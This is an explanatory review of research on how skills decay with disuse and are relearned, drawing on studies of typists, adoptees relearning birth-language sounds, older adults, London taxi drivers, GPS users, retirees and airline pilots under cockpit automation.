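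Arthur and colleagues did not report savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn a skill. They trained everyone for a fixed number of sessions instead of up to a set standard, and nobody replayed the familiar mission between the first test and the last session, so the trainees might have recovered after one session or only after four.

### A head start and a steeper climb

Relearning can save time because people retain some of the skill and so start ahead of beginners. They may also improve faster than beginners at the same level would. These effects are easy to confuse, and a head start alone saves surprisingly little time.

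Suppose that h hours of training bring a trainee to a share 1 − e^(−h/20) of the best possible performance. After 60 hours she is at 95%. She then stops training and loses half of her skill, which leaves her at 47.5%, a level a beginner reaches after about 13 hours. If relearning followed the original curve, she would need the other 47 hours to recover, and her savings in training time would be only about 21%. She would save less than half of the time, despite keeping half of her skill, because the early gains she kept take less time to learn than the later gains she lost.

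If Swift really saved 78% of his training days, he had either lost very little speed or regained it faster than a beginner would have gained it. Cousineau's reaction times suggest that he both started ahead and improved faster. He began at the level of the twelfth session and needed far fewer sessions than the first time to come near his best. Explanations of relearning therefore have to account for how quickly skill returns as well as how much of it survives.

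### What might survive

The oldest explanation is that a memory outlasts the ability to retrieve it. Maxcey and colleagues think their cases lend some support to this view. On their account, people fail to retrieve surviving memories because the situation has changed since they learned them or because later learning gets in the way. They add that the strong form of the hypothesis is probably untestable, since a failure to remember never proves that the memory is still there.

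In 1992 the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork made this idea more precise by proposing that every memory has a storage strength, which reflects how thoroughly a person has learned it, and a retrieval strength, which reflects how easily it comes to mind now. In their theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength but not storage strength, and retrieval strength recovers faster when storage strength is high. A retired typist who starts again may therefore type as badly as a beginner on the first day but will be well ahead after a few days of practice.

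The theory also implies that practice adds most to storage strength when retrieval has become difficult, which is a reason to leave gaps between practice sessions. Its weak point is that storage strength cannot be observed until someone relearns, so a defender of the theory can explain slow relearning by saying that the person never learned the skill well.

Research on mice suggests a possible physical basis for faster relearning. In 2009, neuroscientists using brain imaging reported that mice grew new dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths through which nerve cells receive signals, when they learned new movements. Some of these spines lasted long after training ended. In one experiment, mice grew more spines when they learned a new task but not when they returned to one they already knew. This fits the idea that relearning reuses old connections, but it does not show that the surviving spines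 make relearning faster. Findings about movement in mice also may not apply to human skills such as medical diagnosis.

Measurements in people are much coarser. In *The retrieval of previously learned motor memories is facilitated by the reinstatement*, Rezaei, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2026) scanned 32 people as they steered a cursor that moved 45 degrees away from the direction they pushed. When the participants repeated the task 24 hours later, they corrected their errors faster. Patterns of coordinated brain activity from the first day also returned, mainly in the default mode network, a set of regions that earlier research links to memory and inward-directed thought, and much less in the regions that control movement.

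### Remembering the trick

That location would fit a simpler explanation, that people remember what worked. Someone whose cursor drifts 45 degrees to the right can discover that aiming 45 degrees to the left cancels the drift. The next day she aims left from the start. She has recalled a strategy she could put into words, and her automatic control of movement may have kept nothing. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* (Avraham and Ivry, 2025) argues that most of the savings in experiments of this kind come from recalling such strategies.

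People may also relearn faster without retrieving an old memory, because the first experience made them more responsive to errors. Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, found some evidence for this. They trained 40 people to reach with a cursor that was 30 degrees off, returned the cursor to normal, and then trained them again. They used one-minute pauses to separate learning that vanished within a minute from learning that lasted. Only the short-lived part came back faster the second time, although the lasting part was the one that produced memory a day later.

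If Hadjiosif and colleagues are right, quick relearning is weak evidence that someone has kept a long-term memory. Avraham and Ivry disagree. They think the short-lived part of the learning was deliberate aiming that the method failed to exclude. They point out that in one of their own experiments people reached towards the same area about every two seconds, often enough for a short-lived automatic memory to be detectable, but relearned no faster than they had first learned.

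These explanations lead to different practical advice. If relearning depends mostly on strategies, a rusty professional could gain a lot from an hour with good notes or a former colleague. If it depends on connections that only practice can revive, she needs to do the task. If it depends on a temporary readiness to learn from errors, savings measured after a few minutes or a day can't be used to predict relearning after years. Hill's and Cousineau's results are hard to explain this way, but each comes from only one person.

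### When relearning is weaker

In one type of learning, implicit adaptation, people learn less from a second exposure than from the first. Implicit adaptation is the automatic correction of movement errors, which keeps a person's reach accurate without conscious decisions. Avraham and Ivry isolated it with a cursor that always moved 15 degrees to one side of the target, wherever the person reached. They told people to ignore the cursor, but people's hands still drifted in the opposite direction, as if to correct an error.

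The researchers then brought the reaches back to normal, showed the misleading cursor again and measured how much drift remained after the cursor disappeared. The second drift was 3.5 degrees smaller than the first. One explanation is that the brain responds less to a familiar error. The other is interference, in which two memories attached to the same movement compete.

To decide between them, Avraham and Ivry varied what people saw between the two exposures. The second drift was as large as the first when people saw no cursor, but smaller when they saw a normal cursor or one that gradually returned to normal. Long practice with a normal cursor before any misleading feedback also reduced the first drift, by about as much. Getting used to the error can't explain that result, since these people had not yet experienced the error. The effect was specific to the directions people had practised.

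Avraham and Ivry compare this interference to the finding that animals are slow to learn a tone as a warning signal if they have often heard it without consequence. In their study, the interference came from ordinary accurate movement, so it can arise without a person learning anything unusual.

This is weak evidence about working skills, because the effect is a few degrees of drift measured within one session, and most skills also involve strategies and knowledge that do show savings. But it does mean that what a person does during a gap matters. A surgeon who has spent five years on a robotic system that scales down her hand movements might find that those habits interfere when she returns to ordinary instruments. Avraham and Ivry's results suggest this interference would be worst where the two ways of working feel alike, and milder where the setting is clearly different. Nobody seems to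 have tested this over gaps of years.

### Savings in professional judgement

Most of what people now hand to AI is judgement, such as diagnosis or deciding how to structure a program. Few studies have compared how long professionals take to relearn such a skill with how long they first took to learn it. The original learning time is hard to establish. A radiologist's training lasts years and covers many things that software does not do. Learning to read one type of scan is a small part of that training, and nobody kept a record of the hours spent on it.

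Relearning can take a long time even when the percentage saved is large, because the time left also depends on how long the original training took. Savings of 78% on 50 days of typing practice leave 11 days of relearning, while the same percentage on five years of training leaves about 13 months. A professional who has handed over one part of her job to automation would need to relearn only that part, so 13 months is probably far too high for her.

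Feedback is probably the biggest difference between these tasks and professional work. A typist sees the wrong letter at once, and Ammons's men could see the stylus slip off the target. A doctor who misses a growth may find out years later, or never. Relearning depends on noticing mistakes, so professional judgement may return more slowly than the typing results suggest, unless professionals practise on cases with known answers.

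The work may also change during the gap. A physician returning after five years will find new drugs and guidelines, and some of what she remembers well will be out of date. The naval trainees' results on the new mission suggest that such changes could impair performance more than forgetting does. In military research that Tatel cites, simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher, so even well-defined procedures may not come back quickly.

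Other evidence is more encouraging. Complex skills fade more slowly in most studies, and experts have years of practice. Cousineau's search skill is also a little like reading medical images, but he had learned a handful of fixed shapes, while an endoscopist has to recognise growths that are never quite the same. Her much more varied practice might make the skill more durable, or might mean that there is more of it to lose. It seems reasonable to expect substantial savings in relearning professional judgement, but their size is a guess.

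### The first attempt

Faster relearning doesn't help someone who has to perform immediately. A nurse who can relearn a procedure in a quarter of the original time is still out of practice if a patient needs it on her first day back. Ammons's men looked like beginners for eight minutes. That delay matters little in a retraining programme, but it is far too long for an operator in Bainbridge's control room, who takes over because something has already failed.

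People returning to a skill don't always allow for how rusty they are. Tatel cites research in which motorcyclists who returned after a break rode less well than those who had kept riding, and other research in which returning riders were less likely than other riders to take training. Military doctors back from deployment seem more cautious, reporting low confidence in routine and urgent procedures, especially ones they had rarely performed while away. People who know they are rusty can ask for supervision or a practice session first, if there is time.

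Spreading out the initial training can also reduce skill loss. In the naval study, half of the trainees had their ten sessions within one week and the others over two weeks. On the first attempt after the eight-week gap, the two-week group scored almost as well as before (19.0, down from 20.1), while the one-week group fell from 15.6 to 11.0. The difference between the groups shrank during retraining. Arthur and colleagues suggest that the longer schedule, with eight breaks instead of four, gave people more experience of recovering from short lapses. They concluded that spreading out the training is worth the extra time mainly for people who will have to act without warning, because those who can expect a refresher first will largely catch up.

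## Abilities that may not fully return

The adults who regained typing or visual search skills after years away had each learned a single narrow skill as adults. A loss is more likely to be permanent if the ability depends on experience in early childhood, if the person is old when they try to recover it, or if disuse affects a general ability such as memory or navigation. Researchers have studied all three cases, but few have given people practice and measured how much of the ability returned.

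### A first language forgotten

Children adopted from abroad usually stop hearing their first language immediately. Those who could already talk start to forget words within months, and as adults they report no memory of the language. The ability to distinguish speech sounds also depends on a limited period in childhood. Young babies can distinguish more sounds than their language uses, but towards the end of their first year they become better at distinguishing its sounds than foreign ones.

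Pallier and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested adults whom French families had adopted from Korea as children. On tests of memory for Korean, they did no better than French people who had never been exposed to it. Their brain activity while listening to Korean and French sentences also resembled that of native French speakers. These results suggest that they had lost the language.

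Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, studied relearning instead. They trained 29 Korean adoptees in the Netherlands and 29 other Dutch speakers to tell apart three Korean consonants, in 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days. All three sound roughly like a "t", and Dutch has only one such sound. Both groups did equally poorly at first. The adoptees, who had left Korea about 30 years earlier, then improved faster, and most of the difference appeared in the first half of the training.

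The training involved only listening, but the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more. Korean listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately than the other group's at the end of the training, though not at the start. This result is less certain, because it was statistically significant when the analysis averaged over listeners but not when it averaged over speakers, who varied too much.

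The two studies can both be right, because Pallier and colleagues tested what people could do immediately, while Choi and colleagues measured how quickly they learned. The content of the tests probably also mattered, since understanding a sentence requires far more than telling two sounds apart.

A sensitive enough test can find a trace of a lost language even without retraining. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) recorded the brain's automatic response to occasional changes in a series of repeated syllables, played while people watched a silent film. Adults adopted from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months responded more strongly to a change in Chinese tone than to a change between two Swedish vowels. Chinese students did too, but native Swedes did not. "Irreversible" in the title refers to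 this lasting effect of early exposure, not to the loss of the language. The evidence is modest, because the analysis included only 18 adoptees, and some of them had visited China or had Chinese lessons as children.

In the study by Choi and colleagues, adoptees who had lived in Korea longer did not relearn better. About half had left before they were six months old. The others had left at 17 months or later, and the oldest may already have been speaking in sentences. The researchers conclude that the adoptees retained abstract knowledge of the sound system, which babies acquire very early, rather than remembered words. On a test of childhood vocabulary, the adoptees scored 46% and the other Dutch speakers 48%. Nobody in the study tried to relearn words or grammar, so those may have been lost more completely.

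The adoptees also remained far below native speakers, whose consonants the Korean listeners identified correctly 89% of the time. But the adoptees had practiced for less than two weeks, so this gap is little evidence of how far they could have improved. Better evidence comes from an earlier study that Choi and colleagues discuss, in which adoptees who had taken Korean classes for about two years were no better at hearing Korean sounds than classmates with no early exposure. Early experience may therefore speed up the start of relearning without changing the level people eventually reach.

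### Skills that children hand to machines

If other childhood skills behave like speech sounds, a little early experience could be worth having even if the child then stops. A child who does arithmetic by hand for a year before switching to a calculator might relearn it faster as an adult than someone who never did it. The evidence from adoptees also suggests that people whose early experience ends may never match those who continued.

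Language loss in adopted children is a weak analogy for skill loss from automation. Babies tune in to speech sounds in their first year simply by hearing them, while children learn writing and arithmetic later, through teaching and practice. Adults regularly learn to program or drive from scratch, and these studies provide no evidence of a comparable window for such skills. The adoptees also replaced one language with another, whereas a child who lets software write her essays doesn't gain a second way of writing. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that children adopted from China before the age of three did as well as French-speaking children on a memory task in French, although they used additional brain regions.

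Most school skills are easier to learn in childhood, probably mainly for social reasons. Children have years of free time and teachers whose job is to make them practise. An adult who missed that practice has to find the hours while working, which is difficult even if her brain learns as well as a child's.

### Relearning in later life

Older adults appear to benefit from earlier learning about as much as younger ones, at least over short gaps. In *Visuomotor adaptation across the lifespan* (Clayton, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), 131 people from five age groups played a game in which they moved an alien to a planet with a computer mouse. After some normal trials, the alien moved 45 degrees away from the direction of the hand. Players learned to compensate over 45 trials, had 15 normal trials, and then faced the same shift again. All the groups adapted faster the second time, and the size of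 the improvement did not clearly depend on age.

The oldest group had only 17 people, with an average age of 67, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many of the adults came from the audience of a university lecture series and were probably sharper than average. The session also took only 10 to 15 minutes, which left very little time to forget anything.

Age has some effect on how well people retain a motor skill over longer gaps. In *How aging affects visuomotor adaptation and retention in a precision walking paradigm*, Bakkum, Gunn and Marigold (2021) had people practise placing their feet accurately while wearing prism lenses that distorted their vision. A week later, people aged 60 to 80 relearned the task about as fast as younger people but made larger errors on the first attempt. *Neural correlates of the age-related changes in motor sequence learning*, a 2013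 review, describes a study of mirror tracing in which relearning also differed by age after five years. Older adults still relearned the task faster than they had first learned it, but they gained less from their earlier practice than young and middle-aged people did.

Age differences in learning something new are harder to assess because the results depend on the task. Clayton and colleagues report fairly consistent evidence that older adults learn more slowly and less completely when the cursor is off by 60 degrees or more. Researchers mostly attribute this to the conscious part of learning, such as working out where to aim. The findings for smaller shifts conflict. An older professional may therefore find it easier to regain her old way of working than to learn a new one, though nobody has tested this directly on professional skills.

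Continued practice seems to protect expert skills as people age. In 1996 the psychologists Ralf Krampe and Anders Ericsson compared young and older pianists, both experts and amateurs. The older experts had slowed down on general tests of mental speed as much as other people their age. On tasks related to piano playing, however, they were only slightly behind the young experts, while the older amateurs showed the usual decline. Older experts who had practised more in later life had kept more of their skill, though this may be partly because pianists whose hands still work well have more reason to practise. The study also covers only keeping a skill, not regaining one, because the older experts had not stopped playing and started again.

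Even when older people can relearn a skill, they have less time to benefit from it. Suppose that retraining takes 200 hours for a surgeon of 35 and 300 hours for one of 62. If both retire at 65, the younger surgeon spends under 7 hours retraining for each remaining year of work, and the older one spends 100. Most of that difference comes from the length of their remaining careers, not their learning speed. An employer may well decide that the older surgeon's skill isn't worth recovering, which would make the loss permanent even though she could relearn it.

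### Taxi drivers who stop driving

To acquire "the Knowledge", trainee London taxi drivers usually spend three to four years learning roughly 25,000 streets. Eleanor Maguire's group at University College London found that working drivers have more grey matter than other people in the back of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and less in the front. The difference also appears when taxi drivers are compared with bus drivers, who drive as much but follow fixed routes (*London taxi drivers and bus drivers*, 2006).

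The best evidence that learning causes the difference comes from Woollett's doctoral thesis, *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus* (2010), which Maguire supervised. Woollett scanned trainees before and after training. Grey matter grew in the back of the hippocampus in those who qualified, but not in those who dropped out or in people who had never trained. The trainees who qualified had also studied more hours a week, and Woollett could not rule out that their brains were more adaptable to begin with.

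Woollett then asked whether the effects reverse when drivers retire. She compared ten retired drivers, ten who were still working and ten retired people from other jobs. Eight of the retired drivers and seven of the working ones drove a virtual taxi along 13 routes in a video game's detailed copy of central London. The working drivers' routes were 5.9% longer than ideal, and the retired drivers' were 10.8% longer. The retired drivers recognised London landmarks about as well as the others, so the decline showed up more in planning routes than in recognising places.

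The retired drivers also had less grey matter in the back of the hippocampus than the working drivers, but more than the people from other jobs. Woollett suggests the effects of expertise may be reversible but calls the evidence preliminary. She compared different people at one point in time, and the retired drivers were about three years older on average. Most healthy London drivers keep working into their late seventies or eighties, so those who stop earlier may be unusual in other ways.

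A smaller hippocampus would not show that the skill has gone for good. Woollett describes another study in which young adults learned to juggle over three months. Some areas of their brains grew, but the growth had reversed three months after they stopped. People usually relearn skills like juggling faster than they first learned them, so grey matter is a poor guide to how quickly a skill can be relearned. It is an even poorer guide for ordinary people. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (2020) notes that studies of the general population have found no clear link between the size of the hippocampus and navigation. Nobody has done the direct test, which would be to send retired drivers back to work for a few months and measure their routes again.

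### Finding the way after years of GPS

Most drivers now follow directions from a phone or satellite navigation system. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use relied less on the layout of the landmarks, noticed fewer of them and drew poorer maps. The correlations were weak, at about −0.2, so GPS use explained roughly 4% or 5% of the differences between drivers.

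Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more since the first test had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.52 for map drawing and −0.68 for one of the maze tests. These figures are very imprecise because so few people took part, and the second could plausibly lie between −0.91 and −0.10. Across both parts of the study, 16 of 55 correlations between GPS habits and navigation were statistically significant, and all 16 linked GPS habits to worse navigation.

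People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because drivers who used GPS more did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But in their data, these ratings did not reliably reflect ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes on a later test. People who don't know they navigate poorly might still choose GPS more often. The researchers warn against strong conclusions.

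Other research doesn't settle whether dependence on GPS causes poor navigation. *How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several studies in which people who depend more on GPS are worse at learning new places and more anxious about getting lost. That anxiety could easily be a reason for using GPS as well as a result. A 2022 eye-tracking study, *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, found no significant difference in accuracy or speed on spatial tasks between more and less dependent people, although the more dependent ones looked back at the target more often.

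Experiments show that people learn less about a particular route when they use GPS, but this need not mean that they become worse navigators. In one experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people who walked six routes with GPS were worse at judging direction and drawing the routes than people whom an experimenter had first guided along them.

Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS harms navigation skills mainly by letting people stop paying attention to their surroundings. If so, some of the decline may be a habit of reliance, and people might recover by looking around more. They did not ask anyone to give up GPS, so their study cannot show whether navigation would improve without it, or how soon.

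### Memory after retirement

Retirement ends the regular use of many mental skills at once. *Effect of retirement on cognitive function* (Xue, Cadar and colleagues, 2017) followed 3,433 people who had been London civil servants, for up to 14 years before and 14 years after they retired. Participants repeatedly tried to recall a list of 20 words. Their scores fell by 0.103 words a year before retirement and by 0.143 words a year afterwards, a 38% faster decline. Reasoning and verbal fluency declined at the same rate before and after retirement.

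The extra decline is smaller than the percentage suggests, at about 0.4 words over ten years, or 0.17 SD. At Tatel's average rate of skill decay, a loss of that size would take about two months. Memory in general evidently depends much less on work than a specific skill does on practice.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra decline retirement caused. People may retire because their health or memory is already failing. Xue and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person's decline before and after retirement, and got similar results when they left out people who retired because of ill health or had symptoms of depression. Memory also tends to worsen faster in old age, so aging may explain some of the faster decline after retirement. Reasoning and fluency did not decline faster, which is some evidence against that explanation.

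Memory decline sped up after retirement among people from professional and senior administrative jobs, but not among clerical staff, whose memory had already been declining faster while they worked. This fits the idea that demanding work protects memory. However, clerical staff made up only 12% of the sample, and the difference between job grades was borderline.

Other studies differ on which abilities decline. Andel, Finkel and Pedersen (2019), in *The Role of Retirement in Cognitive Aging*, followed 393 Swedish retirees for more than 20 years. They found that memory was stable before retirement but declined afterward, when verbal and spatial abilities and mental speed also got worse. An American study that Xue and colleagues discuss found that reasoning improved in people who had retired voluntarily or for family reasons.

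Some retirees go back to work, and studying them could show whether the memory loss reverses. Xue and colleagues left them out of the analysis, which makes sense for measuring the effect of retirement, but the study therefore provides no evidence about recovery.

### Which abilities have returned

The table sorts abilities by whether researchers have seen them return with practice, including some from the earlier relearning experiments.

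| Ability | Time away | What happened with practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Returned** | | |
| Following a target on a turntable | about 15 years | Matched recent learners after eight minutes and a rest |
| Searching for trained shapes | 22 years | Near the old best within 15 sessions (one person) |
| Commanding a simulated fleet on familiar missions | 8 weeks | Above the old level after four sessions |
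| **Returned in part** | | |
| Hearing and pronouncing birth-language consonants | about 30 years | Faster learning over 10 to 12 days, but far below native speakers |
| Mirror tracing, in older adults | 5 years | Some savings, but less than in younger people |
| **Untested** | | |
| Taxi drivers' route planning | 3.6 years on average | No retraining |
| Navigation after heavy GPS use | several years | Nobody gave up GPS |
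| Word memory after retirement | up to 14 years | Nobody returned to work |

None of these studies shows that a healthy person permanently lost a skill through disuse alone. That would be difficult to show, because researchers would have to retrain people for months or years and see them level off below their old standard. The birth-language studies come closest, but the training was too short. Krampe and Ericsson's pianists lost general mental speed despite practice, but from ageing rather than disuse.

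The untested abilities are broad, and they resemble what people now hand to AI more closely than a turntable task does. Navigation would be the easiest to test. Researchers could ask heavy GPS users to drive without it for three months while a similar group carries on as before, and give both groups the same navigation tests at the start and the end.

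## What pilots and other operators lose, and how practice restores it

Airline pilots keep flying while machines do much of the work, so their skills don't fall out of use all at once. An autopilot moves the controls. A flight director calculates how to steer and displays a cue, which a pilot flying by hand only has to follow. A flight management computer guides the aircraft along the whole route, and an alerting system monitors the instruments and announces faults.

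Each cockpit system takes over a different part of the job. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the flight director on practises moving the controls, but gets little practice at working out from the instruments what to do. A pilot who lets the computer navigate can still practise navigation by checking its route against the chart, but if her mind wanders instead, the rest of the crew may not notice.

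### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, removed cockpit automation in stages to see which skills had lasted. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments. Eleven still flew without the autopilot at least sometimes, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well. None practised navigating by radio beacon, the method that computer navigation had replaced.

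Each pilot flew into Memphis, an airport most had never used. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out orders but gave no hints. In some parts of the test the pilots flew by hand, with or without the flight director. In others they navigated without the flight management computer or faced instrument faults with the alerts disabled.

| Task with automated help removed | Pilots who made a significant error or omission |
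|---|---|
| **Flying by hand without the flight director** | |
| Staying on the beam that marks the runway's centreline | 1 of 16 |
| Staying on the beam that marks the descent path | 2 of 16 |
| **Navigating without the flight management computer** | |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
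| Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| **Handling faults without alerts** | |
| Noticing a faulty altimeter | 0 of 16 |
| Checking it against the other altimeters | 5 of 16 |
| Diagnosing a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |

The pilots' hands held up better than their planning and diagnosis. Those who strayed from the beams noticed at once and broke off the landing. They had more trouble in the climb after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens quickly. Without the flight director, they missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (The article's text reverses this comparison, but its counts are clear.)

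Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigation error. All but one tuned the beacons correctly, so the pilots had not forgotten how to use them. They made mistakes when they failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The hardest fault was a blockage in the sensors that measure airspeed, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the faults, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

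About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills, while those who stop paying attention to it lose them. With only 16 pilots, it is just as plausible that careful pilots both concentrate and navigate better.

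Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on the computer, and the study had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so it shows what they did badly but not how much skill they had lost. Some of the errors also look like a habit of relying on the computer. A pilot used to a computer that tracks the aircraft's position may not think to check the chart. Casner and colleagues gave the pilots only one attempt, and a second an hour later might have gone much better.

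### Evidence that the hands get rusty too

Other studies have found a greater loss of manual flying skill. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots from one European airline. The pilots were chosen at random and scheduled by their employer, rather than recruited as volunteers like Casner's, because volunteers tend to be better pilots. The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers had averaged 16.6.

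The simulator disabled the autopilot and flight director shortly before landing, in the early morning after a long flight. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the landing guidance beams than a licensing test allows. The captains' average errors were more than twice as large as the first officers'.

The captains were also 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their two most recent simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the result. *Flying the Needles* (2016) addressed some of these differences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, divided by rank and by long-haul or short-haul work. It again found that manual skill had eroded among long-haul pilots, and recent flying predicted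 performance better than time since flight school or total flying hours.

In Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), an examiner judged that a significant proportion of the pilots tested flew poorly by hand. Their performance depended on how much they had hand-flown recently rather than over their careers. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and fell below the standard for an airline licence.

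These results contradict Casner's less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted an error on the beams only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues counted one when the needle was a dot off centre, about half as far. Casner's pilots would probably have failed more often under the stricter rule. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots can still land by hand after years of automation, but less precisely, and that a sizeable minority would fail a test on a given day.

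If recent practice matters more than career hours, the loss is more likely to be reversible, because pilots can resume hand-flying. But Ebbatson's study only compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice, and skilled pilots may hand-fly more because they enjoy it.

### Pilots who stop flying

Not flying at all affects some of the same mental skills. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles with the automation on.

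All the pilots landed safely from a stable approach. Those who had been away had trouble finding the right pages in the flight management computer and took five to eight seconds longer to act on a request from air traffic control. Some forgot to call for the landing checklist. They had lost some of their skill at running the automation, which working airline pilots practise every day. Half of all the pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, but time away can't explain that because current pilots made the mistake as often as the others.

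Eleven of the lapsed pilots came back five months later. One had to abandon the landing because the aircraft was not set up for it, and two forgot to switch on the mode that captures the landing beams. Lubold and colleagues also report that three of five pilots misjudged how fast they needed to climb to meet a request, but that result is doubtful because the researchers' worked answer gives the climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet as 5,000 feet instead of 6,000.

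The lapsed pilots were also older. Their groups had average ages of 60 to 65, compared with 48 and 58 for the two current groups. The study had too few people to separate the effects of age from those of time away from flying, and it did not retrain anyone.

### The COVID-19 groundings

The pandemic grounded many pilots at once, which could have shown how quickly they regain their skills, but most of the published evidence is about loss. According to General Aviation News (2021), many pilots could not meet the rule requiring at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days.

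Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched US pilots' safety reports. Fortune (2021) reports that she found one involving a lack of proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight months, all related to landings. Ten reports are very few, and pilots may have blamed rustiness more readily when people were talking about it. But there were far fewer flights, so the rise per flight was larger than the counts suggest.

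The law firm HFW cites airline industry data showing that unstabilised approaches more than doubled in a year. An approach is unstabilised when the aircraft is not at the right speed, height or settings as it nears the runway. Some of the increase may have come from light traffic, which let controllers offer pilots shorter approaches that leave less time to slow down. Olaganathan advised pilots to refuse these if they didn't feel ready.

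The European Union aviation regulator's *Safety Issue Report* (EASA, 2021) notes that pilots keep gaining expertise after they qualify, so a break from flying also interrupts their learning.

The return to service also made at least one rare emergency more likely. GCC Business News reports that insects had nested in the airspeed sensors of some parked aircraft. Blocked airspeed sensors gave the pilots in Casner's study more trouble than any other fault, and pilots could now face them after months without practice.

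Airlines retrained returning pilots according to how long they had been away, with training that ranged from theory refreshers to several simulator sessions and supervised flights. Records of how many sessions each pilot needed would be some of the best evidence on skill recovery in any profession, but no airline seems to have published them.

### How long lapsed pilots take to recover

Older studies did measure retraining. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1971 study in which commercial pilots' check-flight scores declined until about five and a half years after they qualified. They then needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half of flying to regain proficiency. Private pilots needed 50 minutes of ground instruction and two and a half hours of flying.

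These times are far shorter than the 40 hours or more that a private licence takes in the United States. But the study covered instrument flying, which takes up only a small part of those hours, so the savings may be much lower than they look. A 1972 review that Gawron quotes gives a more careful figure. People usually needed fewer than half as many trials to regain a skill as to learn it, which means savings of more than 50%.

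More initial training doesn't necessarily shorten retraining. In an experiment on instrument flying, one group had ten training trials and another had five. Four months later, the group with more training still performed better, but it needed more trials to get back to its own higher standard. Relative to their original training, both groups needed about the same amount of retraining.

Skill loss may also slow after the first year. In a 1973 study, 15 naval aviators made simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. Groups of about five are too small to establish that the loss levels off, but the result fits studies of school subjects, in which forgetting also slows over time.

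Novices show the same quick recovery on a simpler task. In one simulator experiment, 38 people learned to keep an aircraft level with a control stick over 100 runs of 90 seconds. Those retested after two, three or six months had all got worse by a similar amount, so most of the loss apparently happened in the first two months. After 25 runs at six months, the average error in every group was statistically indistinguishable from that at the end of training. This implies that the group with no practice in between needed about 75% fewer runs to relearn the skill than to learn it. One person in another group was still considerably worse after the 25 runs.

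All these people had learned the skill, stopped using it and then practised under instruction. No study has measured how long it takes to restore navigation skills in pilots who lost them while still flying, like those Casner studied. Such pilots would probably recover quickly, perhaps in a few sessions, since they know the equipment and fly for a living.

### What a refresher practises

Refresher practice preserves a skill by making people use it before it has faded much, but it preserves only the parts they use. All the pilots in Haslbeck's study had four simulator events a year, yet a quarter of the captains exceeded licensing limits when flying by hand. Their recent sessions had given them practice at making decisions rather than at manual flying.

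Flying only to stay proficient may not preserve a pilot's skills either. A 1967 study that Gawron describes compared 176 military pilots, some with regular flying duties and others who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies in every area from take-off to bombing. Their deficiencies were worst in tasks that require taking in information quickly while handling the controls, and were more common among pilots who had flown this way for over two years.

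Handling skills and procedures seem to need different practice schedules. In a 1972 experiment with a simulated spacecraft, control of the craft declined only moderately until three months had passed without practice, while performance on procedures dropped sharply after one month. After the gap, one warm-up run improved people's flying and five restored it to proficiency.

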